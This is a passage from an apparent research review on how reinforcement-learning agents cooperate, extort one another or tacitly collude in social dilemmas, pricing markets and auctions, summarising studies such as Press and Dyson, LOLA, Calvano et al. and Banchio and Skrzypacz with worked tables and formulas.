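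Most games of this kind are too complicated to solve exactly, so Willis and colleagues estimate the level by training agents. They first add agents to the game one at a time, each keeping all its own reward. They then lower k in stages and continue training, looking for the largest k at which the group earns about as much as it ever does. Starting from selfish behaviour makes the test harder because the agents have to replace what they have already learned with cooperation.

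Adding agents was enough to cause a collapse in Commons Harvest, a game similar to Harvest. With two to four agents, all five training runs kept the apples growing. With five to seven, the agents stripped the patches bare. The agent that picks an apple gets all the benefit, while everyone shares the loss from slower regrowth, so each agent's share of that loss shrinks as the group grows.

In one of the seven-agent games, sharing reversed the outcome within a narrow range.

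| Share of own reward kept | Average group reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | 231 |
| 0.33 | 295 | 171 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 45 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 48 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 30 |

Lowering k from 0.33 to 0.29 raised the group's reward by 83% and reduced the variation between runs by almost three quarters. The large variation at higher values of k suggests that some groups had already learned to cooperate while others hadn't. The estimated self-interest level is therefore 0.29, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, because agents at each lower k had trained for longer and had started from what they learned at the previous value. Since k only fell, the results also don't show whether cooperation would survive a return to selfish rewards.

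### Payments that stop working when rewards change

The schemes above transfer a share of the reward. Other methods pay a fixed amount for cooperation, which can fail when the scale of the rewards changes. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, analyse MATE, a method in which agents exchange tokens of fixed value x. In the prisoner's dilemma, tokens raise the reward for mutual cooperation to R + 2x and the reward for cooperating with a defector to S + x. They lower the reward for defecting on a cooperator to T − x. Cooperating is always at least as good as defecting when

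$$x \ge \max\left\{P-S,\ \frac{T-R}{3}\right\}$$

In the running example, x has to be at least 13. Doubling every payoff raises this minimum to 26, although the players face the same strategic choice as before. A token of 13 then no longer makes it worthwhile to cooperate with a defector. The paper's test game had payoffs of T = 0, R = −1, P = −2 and S = −3, so the token had to be worth at least 1. It was worth exactly 1, so any increase in scale made it too small.

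Altmann and colleagues propose an adaptive method called DRIVE, which works in three steps:

1. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its latest reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour subtracts the reported reward from its own average over the current training period and sends back the difference.
3. The reporting agent adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward. Each neighbour subtracts the lowest difference it has sent from its own.

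If one agent repeatedly exploits another in the running example, it reports 50 and its victim sends back 12 − 50 = −38. The exploiter's reward becomes 12 and the victim's becomes 50, so T and S in effect swap, as they would with a mixing weight of 1. Both mixing thresholds are always below 1 in a prisoner's dilemma, so cooperating is the better action whatever the partner does and whatever the scale of the payoffs.

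The researchers tested DRIVE in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in two coin-collecting games and in a harvesting game with 12 agents. They ran each method 20 times for 4,000 training periods. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE reached similar levels of cooperation in the larger games. The researchers then made the rewards grow steadily, shrink exponentially, rise in steps or oscillate. The first three changes had no significant effect on DRIVE. Oscillation caused brief drops in cooperation when rewards came close to zero. MATE maintained cooperation only when rewards grew steadily in the harvesting game, and in some other cases it did worse than learners with no incentive payments.

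The threshold for x explains only some of these failures. MATE's cooperation also fell when payoffs shrank, even though a token of 1 is more than large enough in that case. A scheme that shares a fixed fraction of the reward should also keep working after rescaling, because the thresholds for w are ratios of payoff differences, but Altmann and colleagues didn't include one in their comparison. They tested inequity aversion with the weights that Hughes and colleagues used, and it failed in the prisoner's dilemma even before the payoffs changed.

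DRIVE also relies on assumptions that may not hold outside a simulation. The proof that it withstands changing rewards assumes that every agent's rewards change in the same way. Wear in a single agent's sensor would break that assumption, although Altmann and colleagues give worn sensors as a reason for developing the method. Agents must also report truthfully, since a false reply can penalise an agent that has done nothing wrong. The theory shows that DRIVE makes cooperation the better choice, but it does not guarantee that agents will learn to cooperate.

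### Changing only one learner's objective

A designer often controls only one of the agents, and giving that agent a fixed weight on its partner's payoff can then backfire. At R = 48 and w = 0.35, the agent's own reward function gives it more for cooperating, even when its partner defects. A selfish partner does best by defecting, so the agent gets a payoff of 12 and the partner gets 50.

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) studies an objective that guards against this. It compares selfish and fairness-minded learners, which both try small changes to their strategies. A selfish learner keeps only changes that raise its own payoff. A fairness-minded learner usually keeps changes that raise the players' total payoff when their payoffs are similar, but as the payoffs move apart, it more often keeps changes that reduce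 the difference. Both learners use memory-one strategies that can include random choices, and they compare calculated long-run payoffs instead of learning values from experience as Q-learners do.

In the main experiment, cooperating lowered a player's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 2, so T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. From 100,000 random starting points, about 6% of selfish pairs reached mutual cooperation, and the great majority ended in mutual defection. When one learner was fairness-minded and the other selfish, most pairs cooperated.

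The same change helped pairs that began by always defecting. Two selfish learners never escaped mutual defection, whatever the ratio of benefit to cost. A fairness-minded learner starts to cooperate occasionally because this raises the total payoff. Its own payoff falls at first, but once it cooperates more readily after its partner has cooperated, cooperation becomes profitable for the selfish partner too.

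In the snowdrift game, pairs of selfish learners often ended up with one always cooperating and the other always defecting. Pairs with one fairness-minded learner usually reached an equal outcome, either by both cooperating or by taking turns. In stag hunts, even two fairness-minded learners could get stuck in mutual defection, because their payoffs were already equal and neither could raise the total by changing its strategy alone.

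McAvoy and colleagues also let the learning rules compete, with more successful rules spreading. Selfish learning won when players changed their learning rules about as often as their strategies. When they changed rules less often, so that each rule had time to shape how the partner played, fairness-minded learning could displace selfish learning in many of the games.

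## When does one learner exploit another?

A learner that keeps cooperating with a permanent defector earns S each round when it could earn P by defecting, so it should soon learn to stop. Exploitation can last only if the victim earns more by cooperating than by defecting, so its partner has to cooperate just often enough to keep it cooperating. Rewarding both agents for beating each other doesn't produce lasting exploitation, because it pushes them both towards defection. The two agents have to differ, for example in whether they are still learning, where they started or how much they explore.

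### How extortion works

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player can impose such an arrangement with a memory-one strategy. The strategy of this player, X, consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome of the last round. Let v be the long-run share of rounds that end in each outcome. Over a long game, X's cooperation rate is the same whether one counts current rounds or previous ones, so whatever its partner Y does,

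$$v_{CC}(p_{CC}-1)+v_{CD}(p_{CD}-1)+v_{DC}\,p_{DC}+v_{DD}\,p_{DD}=0$$

X sets its probabilities so that the number multiplying each v is proportional to

$$(\text{X's payoff}-P)-\chi\,(\text{Y's payoff}-P)$$

for that outcome. Since the sum is zero, the average payoffs must then satisfy

$$s_X-P=\chi\,(s_Y-P)$$

X's gain over the mutual-defection payoff is χ times Y's, where χ is the extortion factor. The table shows an example with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and χ = 3. X's move is listed first.

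| Last round | X's payoff − 1 | 3 × (Y's payoff − 1) | Difference | Chance that X cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 2 | 6 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 0.85 |
| CD | −1 | 12 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 0.50 |
| DC | 4 | −3 | 7 | 7/26 = 0.27 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any divisor of 13 or more gives valid probabilities, so 26 is a free choice. A larger divisor makes X respond more weakly to what Y does.

If Y always cooperates, X cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. Y then averages 21/11, or about 1.9, and X averages 41/11, or about 3.7. X gains 2.7 over mutual defection and Y gains 0.9. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes the general result that either player can enforce a linear relation between the two payoffs by responding only to the outcome of the previous round. Press and Dyson also found strategies that fix the partner's score.

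### Why a learner gives in

If Y always defects, X soon does the same, and both earn 1. Y can do better only by cooperating, and each gain it makes gives X a gain three times as large. A learner that follows its own reward ends up always cooperating, because that earns it the most it can get from X. Press and Dyson conclude that giving in is the best response for a player that adjusts its strategy only to raise its own score.

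The relation applies to long-run averages, so an impatient learner may not cooperate every time. With the probabilities in the table, always cooperating is the best reply only if δ is at least about 0.89. Just below that value, Y does better by defecting after mutual cooperation, when X is most likely to cooperate again.

Extortion also fails against itself. If both players use the strategy, each one's gain over P must be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. Neither player cooperates after mutual defection, so once they reach it they stay there.

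### Refusing to give in

Y can also commit to a strategy of its own and leave X to adjust. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, call a strategy unbending if an extortioner facing it earns the most by settling for an equal split. Some of these strategies use the same algebra as extortion but measure payoffs from R instead of P. For example, Y can enforce

$$R-s_Y=2\,(R-s_X)$$

This makes Y fall short of the mutual-cooperation payoff by twice as much as X does. One version cooperates every time after mutual cooperation, 30% of the time after being exploited, 80% after exploiting X and 20% after mutual defection. Solving the two players' equations together gives X's payoff for each extortion factor. The table compares this generous strategy with two others.

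| Extortion factor | Y always cooperates | Y is generous | Y plays win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal split) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00, if both start by cooperating |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.33 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 2.20 | 2.36 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 2.05 | 2.56 |

The more X demands against the generous strategy, the more it loses. But Y also loses by resisting, earning 1.4 at a factor of 3, compared with 1.9 if it gave in. Y benefits from resisting only if X is also a learner and eventually lowers its demand.

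Win-stay lose-shift is a less reliable defence. Any factor above 1 eventually ends mutual cooperation for good, which leaves X with less than 3. But once cooperation has ended, X earns more at a factor of 10 than at 2, so an extortioner that adjusts in small steps would raise its factor. This reverses if T + S is below 2P. Chen and Fu point out that X then earns less than its win-stay lose-shift partner. Raising the factor in that case increases X's losses.

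In the running example, T + S is 62 and 2P is 50, so S would have to fall below 0 for the reversal to occur. At S = −10 and a factor of 3, the extortioner would average 19.9 and its partner 23.3, both less than the 25 each would get from mutual defection.

### Identical learners, unequal outcomes

An extortioner has an advantage because its strategy stays fixed while its partner learns. *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujimoto and Kaneko, 2019) asks whether exploitation can also arise when both players learn in the same way. Each player has two probabilities of cooperating, one for when its partner has just cooperated and one for when its partner has just defected. Each gradually adjusts these probabilities to raise its own long-run payoff, treating the other's strategy as fixed.

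From 10,000 combinations of starting strategies, pairs reached only full cooperation or full defection when T = 5, R = 4.5, P = 1 and S = 0. At R = 3, many pairs ended up in between, often with one player cooperating more than the other. Fujimoto and Kaneko found that these intermediate outcomes require

$$T-R>P-S$$

One learner can exploit another only if the gain from defecting on a cooperator exceeds the loss from cooperating with a defector. Defecting then becomes more tempting as the partner cooperates more, which can stop a rise in cooperation short of full cooperation. If the gain is smaller than the loss, more cooperation makes further cooperation more attractive, and the players move toward full cooperation or full defection. In the running example, the threshold is R = 37, so unequal outcomes are possible at R = 32 but not at 40 or 48.

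The following pair of strategies is one such outcome at R = 3, calculated from their equations.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates after partner cooperates | 45% | 90% |
| Cooperates after partner defects | 7% | 47% |
| Cooperates overall | 30% | 60% |
| Average payoff | 2.92 | 1.42 |

Player 2, the exploited player, can't improve its payoff by cooperating less, because player 1 would respond by cooperating less too, and the two effects cancel out. Player 2 has therefore already optimised its strategy, given how player 1 responds. Player 1 also has no reason to cooperate more.

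The starting strategies determine whether a pair ends in cooperation, defection or exploitation, and who exploits whom. The basins of attraction are intricate, so a slight change in the starting strategies can change the outcome completely. However, these players know their long-run payoffs exactly and never explore. Meylahn and Schäfer's Q-learners do explore, and they took turns exploiting each other instead.

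### Anticipating how the other player learns

A player that understands how its partner learns doesn't have to commit to one fixed strategy. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies play against opponents whose average regret approaches zero. A learner's average regret is how much more it would have earned per round by always playing the single action that was best over the whole history. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a learner ends up defecting, so the other player can't exploit it.

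Other games leave more room for exploitation. In the earlier example of two firms whose price is 1 minus their total output, each firm produces 1/3 in equilibrium and earns 0.111. If one firm always produces 1/2 instead, a no-regret rival learns to produce 1/4. The committed firm's profit rises to 0.125, while its rival's falls to 0.063. Buyers benefit because the price falls from 0.33 to 0.25. Deng and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a strategic player can always earn at least what it would by committing first, known as its Stackelberg payoff.

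A strategic player can sometimes earn more by changing its behaviour at the right moment. Suppose the learner always picks the action that would have earned the most so far. The table gives the strategic player's payoff first and the learner's second.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The strategic player can't earn more than 0 by committing to a fixed mixture of Up and Down. It can earn more by playing Up for the first 1,000 rounds, while the learner picks Left, and then switching to Down. After about 100 more rounds, the total for Left has fallen below zero, and the learner moves to Right. The learner doesn't pick Middle, the best reply to Down, because Middle's total is still far below zero from the first 1,000 rounds. The strategic player earns 2 a round for about 900 rounds, which averages 0.9 a round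 over the whole game.

This works because the learner gives old rounds as much weight as recent ones. Deng and colleagues show that it can't work if the learner has only two actions. It also fails against learners with no swap regret, a stricter standard under which the learner couldn't have gained by replacing every use of one action with another.

Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, built a similar kind of foresight into the learning rule. An ordinary learner changes its strategy θ₁ in the direction that raises its value V₁ against the partner's current strategy θ₂. Their method, LOLA, assumes that the partner is about to take a learning step of size η, and adds a term for the effect on that step:

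$$\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial \theta_1}+\eta\,\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial \theta_2}\,\frac{\partial^2 V_2}{\partial \theta_1\,\partial \theta_2}$$

The last factor measures how player 1's strategy changes the direction in which player 2 learns. If rewarding cooperation will teach player 2 to cooperate, the extra term pushes player 1 towards rewarding it, even when that lowers player 1's immediate payoff. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA learners reached tit-for-tat and cooperated, while ordinary learners defected. When a LOLA learner played an ordinary learner, the LOLA learner earned the higher payoff.

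LOLA looks only a short way ahead and requires knowledge of its partner's learning rule. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removes the need for that knowledge by treating each complete repeated game as one move in a larger game. An agent trained this way can also plan across its partner's whole learning process. It learned on its own to extort ordinary learners, which lack this foresight, but two such agents cooperated with each other.

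### Exploration as a competitive choice

A firm that buys a learning program may not be able to give it this kind of foresight, but it can choose the program's settings. In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, Conjeaud (2026) lets two players each choose an exploration rate for a memoryless Q-learner and collect its long-run payoff. The learners play several games, including Banchio and Mantegazza's shared-pool dilemma.

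At g = 1.7, the payoffs are T = 3.7, R = 3.4, P = 2 and S = 1.7. The table uses Conjeaud's payoff formula to show how both learners' payoffs change when A raises its exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.3 while B stays at 0.1. Each entry gives A's payoff and then B's.

| Preferred actions | A explores at 0.1 | A explores at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3.33 and 3.33 | 3.36 and 3.16 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 3.60 and 1.80 | 3.57 and 1.97 |
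| Both defect | 2.07 and 2.07 | 2.04 and 2.24 |

While both learners prefer cooperation, A's extra random defections raise its payoff by 0.03 per round and lower B's by 0.17. Exploration also changes how long each phase lasts. Because A tries defection more often, it learns sooner that defecting earns more, and it exploits B until B also switches to defection. In Conjeaud's simulations at this g, the learner that explored more entered these phases of exploitation more often and stayed in them longer, while phases of mutual cooperation became shorter.

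A loses this advantage if it explores too much, because mutual cooperation stops appearing and A is left in the bottom row, where exploring only lowers its payoff. Each player therefore gains by exploring somewhat more than its rival, provided the cooperation it exploits survives. When both do this, they explore more than would maximise their joint payoff. Conjeaud found the same pattern in a simulated pricing market with 15 possible prices. Adding players to the dilemma lowered payoffs further, because each player's exploration did less damage to overall cooperation and so reduced that player's own payoff less.

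Conjeaud also proves that both players earn more than the competitive payoff in every equilibrium of this choice. If a player earned no more than that against a rival that explores, it could stop exploring. Its learner would eventually settle on defection, while the rival would still sometimes cooperate by accident. Against a rival with ε = 0.1, the player would earn 2.085, slightly more than the 2 from mutual defection. The collusion that the proof guarantees may therefore be very small.

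### Would designers choose collusive learners?

In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) let designers choose the learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor together. They simulated a million combinations of two learners, using ten values for each parameter. Both sellers chose a whole-number price from 0 to 6, and the cheaper one took the whole market. If both charge 3, each earns 4.5, but a seller that undercuts to 2 earns 8.

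The only equilibrium was for both designers to choose α = 0.12, ε = 0.278 and δ = 0.22. Prices then fluctuated, and profits were only slightly above the competitive level. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that designers must coordinate their settings to produce strongly collusive prices, and they regard such coordination as explicit collusion.

Joint outcomes were best when a fast-learning, patient seller that explored often was paired with a slow-learning, impatient one that explored little. The seller that explored less earned more, whereas in Conjeaud's cooperative phases the learner that explored more had the advantage. This may be because random defections exploit a cooperating partner, while random high prices give a rival easy chances to undercut. The two sellers also differed in learning speed and patience, so exploration alone may not explain who earned more.

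Carissimo and colleagues added up profits over 40,000 rounds, so profit lost while learning lowered a learner's total. When they judged the learners only by their learned pricing rules, the equilibrium moved to ε = 0.44 and δ = 0.99. The settings a designer would choose therefore depend strongly on whether profit lost during exploration counts.

A firm might train a program in simulation before using it. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, let sellers choose among ten combinations of a starting policy and a learning rate, then compete for 10,000 rounds. The starting policies had colluded to different degrees in training, and some held up better against an opponent trying to exploit them. The results use a collusion index that is 0% at competitive profits and 100% at monopoly profits.

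When both sellers had a unit cost of 1, the index was about 70% in the equilibrium where both chose the same single option, and about 50% in another where they chose at random among three. These choices were stable only among the ten options available, though a further test with more learning rates also supported collusion.

When both sellers' costs fell to 0.8, undercutting became more attractive, and the only definite choice that remained an equilibrium was a policy that had colluded little in training. When only one seller's cost fell to 0.8, that seller chose such policies almost exclusively, and collusion didn't last. Lower starting estimates also reduced collusion, because sellers then favoured policies that were harder to exploit.

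Luo and colleagues repeated the test with upper-confidence-bound learners, which favour actions they have tried less often. These colluded more than the Q-learners, but a Q-learner with random starting estimates could exploit most of them, so a seller would have reason to abandon them. The Q-learners colluded most when the two policies had trained together, with an index above 80% and little or no further learning. Designers who coordinated before the competition would therefore gain more than those who chose their policies separately.

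## Do pricing and bidding algorithms tip in the same way?

In a prisoner's dilemma, two shops can charge only a high or a low price. With more prices to choose from, they can also collude partially, so a small change in patience or demand might move prices a little instead of switching them between extremes.

### The standard market

The usual test market comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). Two sellers offer similar products and set their prices at the same time. At prices p₁ and p₂, the first seller sells

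$$q_1=\frac{e^{(2-p_1)/\mu}}{e^{(2-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(2-p_2)/\mu}+1}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy nothing. The parameter μ, usually 0.25, measures how different the products seem to buyers. At a lower μ, a small price cut wins more customers. Each unit costs 1 to make, so the first seller's profit is (p₁ − 1)q₁.

If the sellers met only once, each would charge about 1.47 in equilibrium and earn 0.223. Their joint profit is highest when both charge about 1.92 and earn 0.337 each. The collusion index places the actual profit between these two levels:

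$$\text{index}=\frac{\text{average profit}-0.223}{0.337-0.223}$$

Profit rises fastest just above the competitive price, so two sellers charging 1.70, halfway between the two prices, already score about 0.7.

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) simulates this market with 15 equally spaced prices, from just below 1.47 to just above 1.92. Each seller is a Q-learner that remembers both prices from the last round. There are 225 possible pairs of remembered prices and 15 prices to choose from after each, so a seller keeps 3,375 estimates, compared with eight in the prisoner's dilemma. Over a million rounds, each seller's exploration rate falls from 100% to about 2%.

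To find out what keeps prices high, researchers force one trained seller to cut its price and record what follows. Calvano and colleagues' sellers charged low prices for a limited time, then gradually returned to high ones. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, found the same pattern when both sellers changed prices at the same time.

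### Patience raises prices gradually

Eschenbaum and Meylahn ran the market at six discount factors.

| δ | Mean collusion index | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 500 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 200 |
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 200 |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 500 |

The index barely changes until δ reaches 0.5, then climbs. There could still be a jump between two neighbouring values of δ, but the largest increase, between δ = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, is only about half of the total rise. These averages don't support the idea that pricing algorithms start to collude at one critical discount factor.

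They also don't follow the game-theoretic threshold. Against a rival that charges 1.92, the most profitable price cut is to about 1.66, which earns 0.4117. Using the grim-trigger formula with more exact profits, the monopoly price can be an equilibrium when

$$\delta \ge \frac{0.4117-0.3375}{0.4117-0.2229}\approx 0.39$$

The index rose by only 0.03 between δ = 0.3 and δ = 0.5, the range that contains this threshold. A price of 1.70 requires a δ of only 0.17 and would have given the learners an index of 0.7, but at δ = 0.3 their index was far below that.

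In the main runs of the prisoner's dilemma, the average was smooth, but individual pairs cooperated almost always or almost never. Here individual pairs also reached intermediate outcomes. At δ = 0.95, the lowest index in 500 runs was 0.13, while some runs exceeded 0.8.

The index of 0.20 at δ = 0.1 is weak evidence of collusion. It corresponds to prices about one and a half steps above the competitive price. When both sellers are one step above the competitive price, a seller that cuts to it gains less than 0.1% in profit, which is hard for a noisy learner to detect.

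A different learning rule, Decentralized Q-learning, did produce an abrupt change. Under this rule, sellers revise their strategies only after long batches of rounds. Eschenbaum and Meylahn tested it with five prices and batches of a million rounds. The mean index was 0.56 at δ = 0.9, but at δ = 0.95 every run fell to the competitive outcome. More patient learners need longer batches to converge, and the batch length had not changed. A firm that made its software more patient without lengthening the batches could therefore end up with lower prices.

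The number of sellers changes the theoretical threshold more than the similarity of their products does. The δ required to sustain the monopoly price rises from 0.39 with two sellers to 0.49 with three and 0.56 with four, because a seller that undercuts can take customers from more rivals. With two sellers, the threshold rises only to 0.40 when μ is 0.1 and to 0.44 when μ is 0.5. These figures indicate which changes make collusion harder to sustain, but they don't predict the index, because learners' behavior doesn't follow the threshold closely.

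### The size of the price step

Restricting sellers to a few prices can make a gradual change in collusion abrupt. In the five-price version, the two prices nearest the competitive level are about 1.43 and 1.56, which give collusion indices of −0.16 and 0.32. The mean index rose from −0.03 at δ = 0.1 to 0.32 at δ = 0.3, and was 0.33 at δ = 0.5.

Sellers can stay at 1.56 without punishing each other. If both charge 1.56, each earns 0.259. If one cuts its price to 1.43, the next price down, it earns only 0.254 because the cut is too large. So 1.56 is an equilibrium even in a single round, as is 1.43. With finer price steps, a smaller cut would be profitable, and 1.56 would no longer be an equilibrium.

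Other results on step size are mixed. Eschenbaum and Meylahn found that the index at δ = 0.95 rose from 0.65 to 0.86 with 21 prices, but those learners also trained for twice as long. Rawat (2026), in *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, reports that Klein (2021) found more collusion with finer steps, which let sellers retaliate by small amounts. In Rawat's own auctions, changing the number of possible bids made little difference.

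### Learning from prices not charged

In the prisoner's dilemma, the coupling that lets learners without memory cooperate ended when they also updated their estimate for the action they had not taken. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design and Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) tested the same change on pricing programs. Sellers that updated their estimates for every price competed until price fell to cost, while sellers that updated only the estimate for the price they had charged kept prices above the competitive level.

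The change affects what a seller learns from each round but not any payoff. A seller can update every price only if it sees its rival's price and knows the demand.

### Changing prices at different times

Most simulations also have both sellers change their prices at the same time. Conjeaud and colleagues instead let each seller change its price at random times, and whenever one did, the other changed its price too with probability q. The timing of price changes therefore ranges from independent at q = 0 to simultaneous at q = 1.

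For sellers without memory, collusion almost disappeared when q was low. In a two-price version, if both sellers are charging the low price and one tries the high price again, its rival stays at the low price and takes most of the customers. The high price then looks unprofitable, and the attempt fails. When the researchers switched a cooperating pair from simultaneous to independent timing mid-run, the sellers' estimates fell and both ended up charging the low price most of the time.

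For sellers with memory, the effect depended on what they could observe. Those that saw the rival's current price still colluded at q = 0, and they responded to price cuts by punishing and then returning to high prices. Sellers that saw only the rival's average price since their own last price change did not collude at q = 0. At low q, their index was barely above what random pricing would give, and the researchers detected hardly any punishment. These results come from only ten runs at each value of q, but the difference between the two groups is large.

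### Punishment or poor exploration?

In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) attribute high prices in these simulations to too little exploration. On this view, the sellers stop experimenting before they discover that undercutting is profitable.

This is plausible because each seller has so much to learn. In the replication, each seller makes about 245,000 random choices over the million rounds. Spread evenly, that is about 73 tries for each of its 3,375 estimates, and the rival's behaviour keeps changing. Rawat also cites a proof by Douglas and colleagues (2024) that certain simple learners always end up colluding if they choose without randomness, while persistent random exploration prevents it.

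Other evidence suggests that the sellers' responses may not be punishments. Conjeaud and colleagues describe work by Epivent and Lambin (2024) in which learners cut their prices after a rival raised its price, just as they did after a rival cut its price. A seller protecting high prices would have no reason to punish a rival for charging more. The learners responded this way even when they had learned prices below the competitive level.

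In reply, Calvano and colleagues (2023) accept that some high prices result from poor exploration, but distinguish this "spurious" collusion from genuine collusion, in which learners reward high prices and punish cuts. Eschenbaum and Meylahn's work helps tell the two apart. They take a trained pair of sellers, switch off exploration and learning, and trace where play goes from each of the 225 possible price pairs. If the sellers punish deviations, many of these paths should pass through the same punishment prices before returning to the usual ones.

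The most collusive runs had a bottleneck, a single price pair that nearly all return paths passed through. In the median run among those at δ = 0.95 with a collusion index above 0.8, this pair was on the return paths of 223 of the other 224 price pairs. Across all 1,800 runs, the size of the bottleneck had a correlation of 0.67 with the collusion index.

But a bottleneck doesn't prove that punishment works. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn paired sellers that had trained with different partners, the mean index fell from 0.65 to 0.14. The largest bottleneck still covered 89 price pairs on average, but its size was no longer clearly related to the index. The sellers had learned responses that suited a particular partner and did little to support high prices with a new one.

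Both explanations can be true of the same pair. A seller may learn to respond to price cuts in a way that makes them unprofitable, and the pair may keep this arrangement only because exploration fades before the arrangement breaks down. Fading exploration also preserved cooperation in some of the prisoner's dilemmas described earlier. A stronger test would be to force one seller to cut its price and then add up its discounted profits. If that seller earns more than it would have without the cut, its rival's response isn't an effective punishment.

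### How the payment rule changes what bidders learn

In an auction, the payment rule determines the reward that each bid produces. *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) compares two common formats with different payment rules. The highest bidder wins in both, but pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the second-highest bid in a second-price auction.

The two bidders are Q-learners without memory. Both value the item at 1 and choose bids from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. In a single first-price or second-price auction, the only equilibrium is for both to bid 0.95. Over 1,000 runs of a million auctions each, the learners' final bids earned the auctioneer an average of 0.95 per auction in the second-price format but only 0.24 in the first-price format.

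The table shows what a bidder earns on average if its rival bids 0.30.

| Own bid | First-price | Second-price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 (tie) | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

In the second-price auction, every bid above 0.30 earns the same, so a bidder that outbids its rival may bid anything up to 0.95 and has no incentive to lower its bid afterward. The loser then has to try higher bids, and both bidders end up at the top of the range.

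In the first-price auction, the overtaking bidder learns to win by as little as possible, so it settles on a bid of 0.35. The loser tries other bids and may match it. Each then earns 0.325 on average, less than its earlier average of 0.35 from tying at 0.30, so both tend to return to 0.30. When Banchio and Skrzypacz kept exploration at a low constant rate for 100 million auctions, bids kept moving among several low levels.

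The theory of repeated games doesn't explain why the learners colluded only in the first-price auction. If both bidders keep to the lowest bid and punish any deviation forever, collusion requires a discount factor (δ) of about 0.49 in the first-price auction and 0.51 in the second-price auction. If they take turns winning, collusion should be much easier in the second-price auction, because it requires a δ of only about 0.03, compared with about 0.6 in the first-price auction. The learners had a δ of 0.99, which satisfies all of these conditions.

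Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several other explanations. The difference between the formats remained when they restricted the learners' experiments to neighbouring bids, which gave the learners an equal chance of finding a profitable deviation in both. Starting both bidders at 0.40 didn't help them collude in the second-price auction. But when the researchers added an artificial push towards lower bids, bidders in both formats ended up below the competitive level. This supports the idea that the first-price rule matters because it rewards the winner for bidding less.

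They also tried payment rules where the winner paid a weighted average of the two bids. As the weight moved from the losing bid to the winning bid, the share of runs that ended competitively fell gradually. At intermediate weights, some runs were competitive and others collusive. The payment rule changed the odds of each outcome, much as higher payoffs changed the odds of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

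### Telling losers the winning bid

A losing bidder in these simulations learns only that it lost. If the auctioneer also reveals the winning bid, the bidder can calculate what every possible bid would have earned. If its rival has moved from 0.30 to 0.35, for example, a bid of 0.30 would now lose every time, so the bidder quickly lowers its estimate of what 0.30 earns and stops trying to return to it. In 500 runs of the first-price auction with this information, the bidders competed almost perfectly, with bids around 0.90.

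In 2019, Google moved its display-advertising auctions from second-price to first-price and started telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that bidding algorithms that remember past auctions could use this information to take turns winning instead of competing.

### Other bidders, other results

Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024) reproduced the low first-price bids in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, but found that they depended on the Q-learners' settings even when both bidders were the same. The researchers saw no collusion when a Q-learner faced other common learning algorithms, such as Exp3 or Thompson sampling.

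Low revenue can also result from what bidders aim to maximise. Bichler and colleagues point out that firms that bid on behalf of advertisers often maximise return on investment (profit divided by the price paid) rather than profit, which makes winning at a very low price especially attractive.

They solve the first-price auction for two bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with a minimum bid of 0.05. A bidder with a value of 1 bids 0.50 if it maximises expected profit, but only 0.25 if it maximises expected return on investment. Their formulas imply that average revenue falls from about 0.34 to 0.18. In a second-price auction, both kinds of bidder bid their full value, so revenue stays at 0.34. An auctioneer could mistake the lower first-price revenue for a sign of collusion, although each bidder is playing its equilibrium strategy.

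Rawat compared the formats across many more settings and three families of bidding software.

| Bidders | Effect of first-price on revenue |
|---|---|
| Q-learners, item always worth 1 | none detected (0.819 against 0.813) |
| Contextual bandits | lower |
| Budget pacers | higher |

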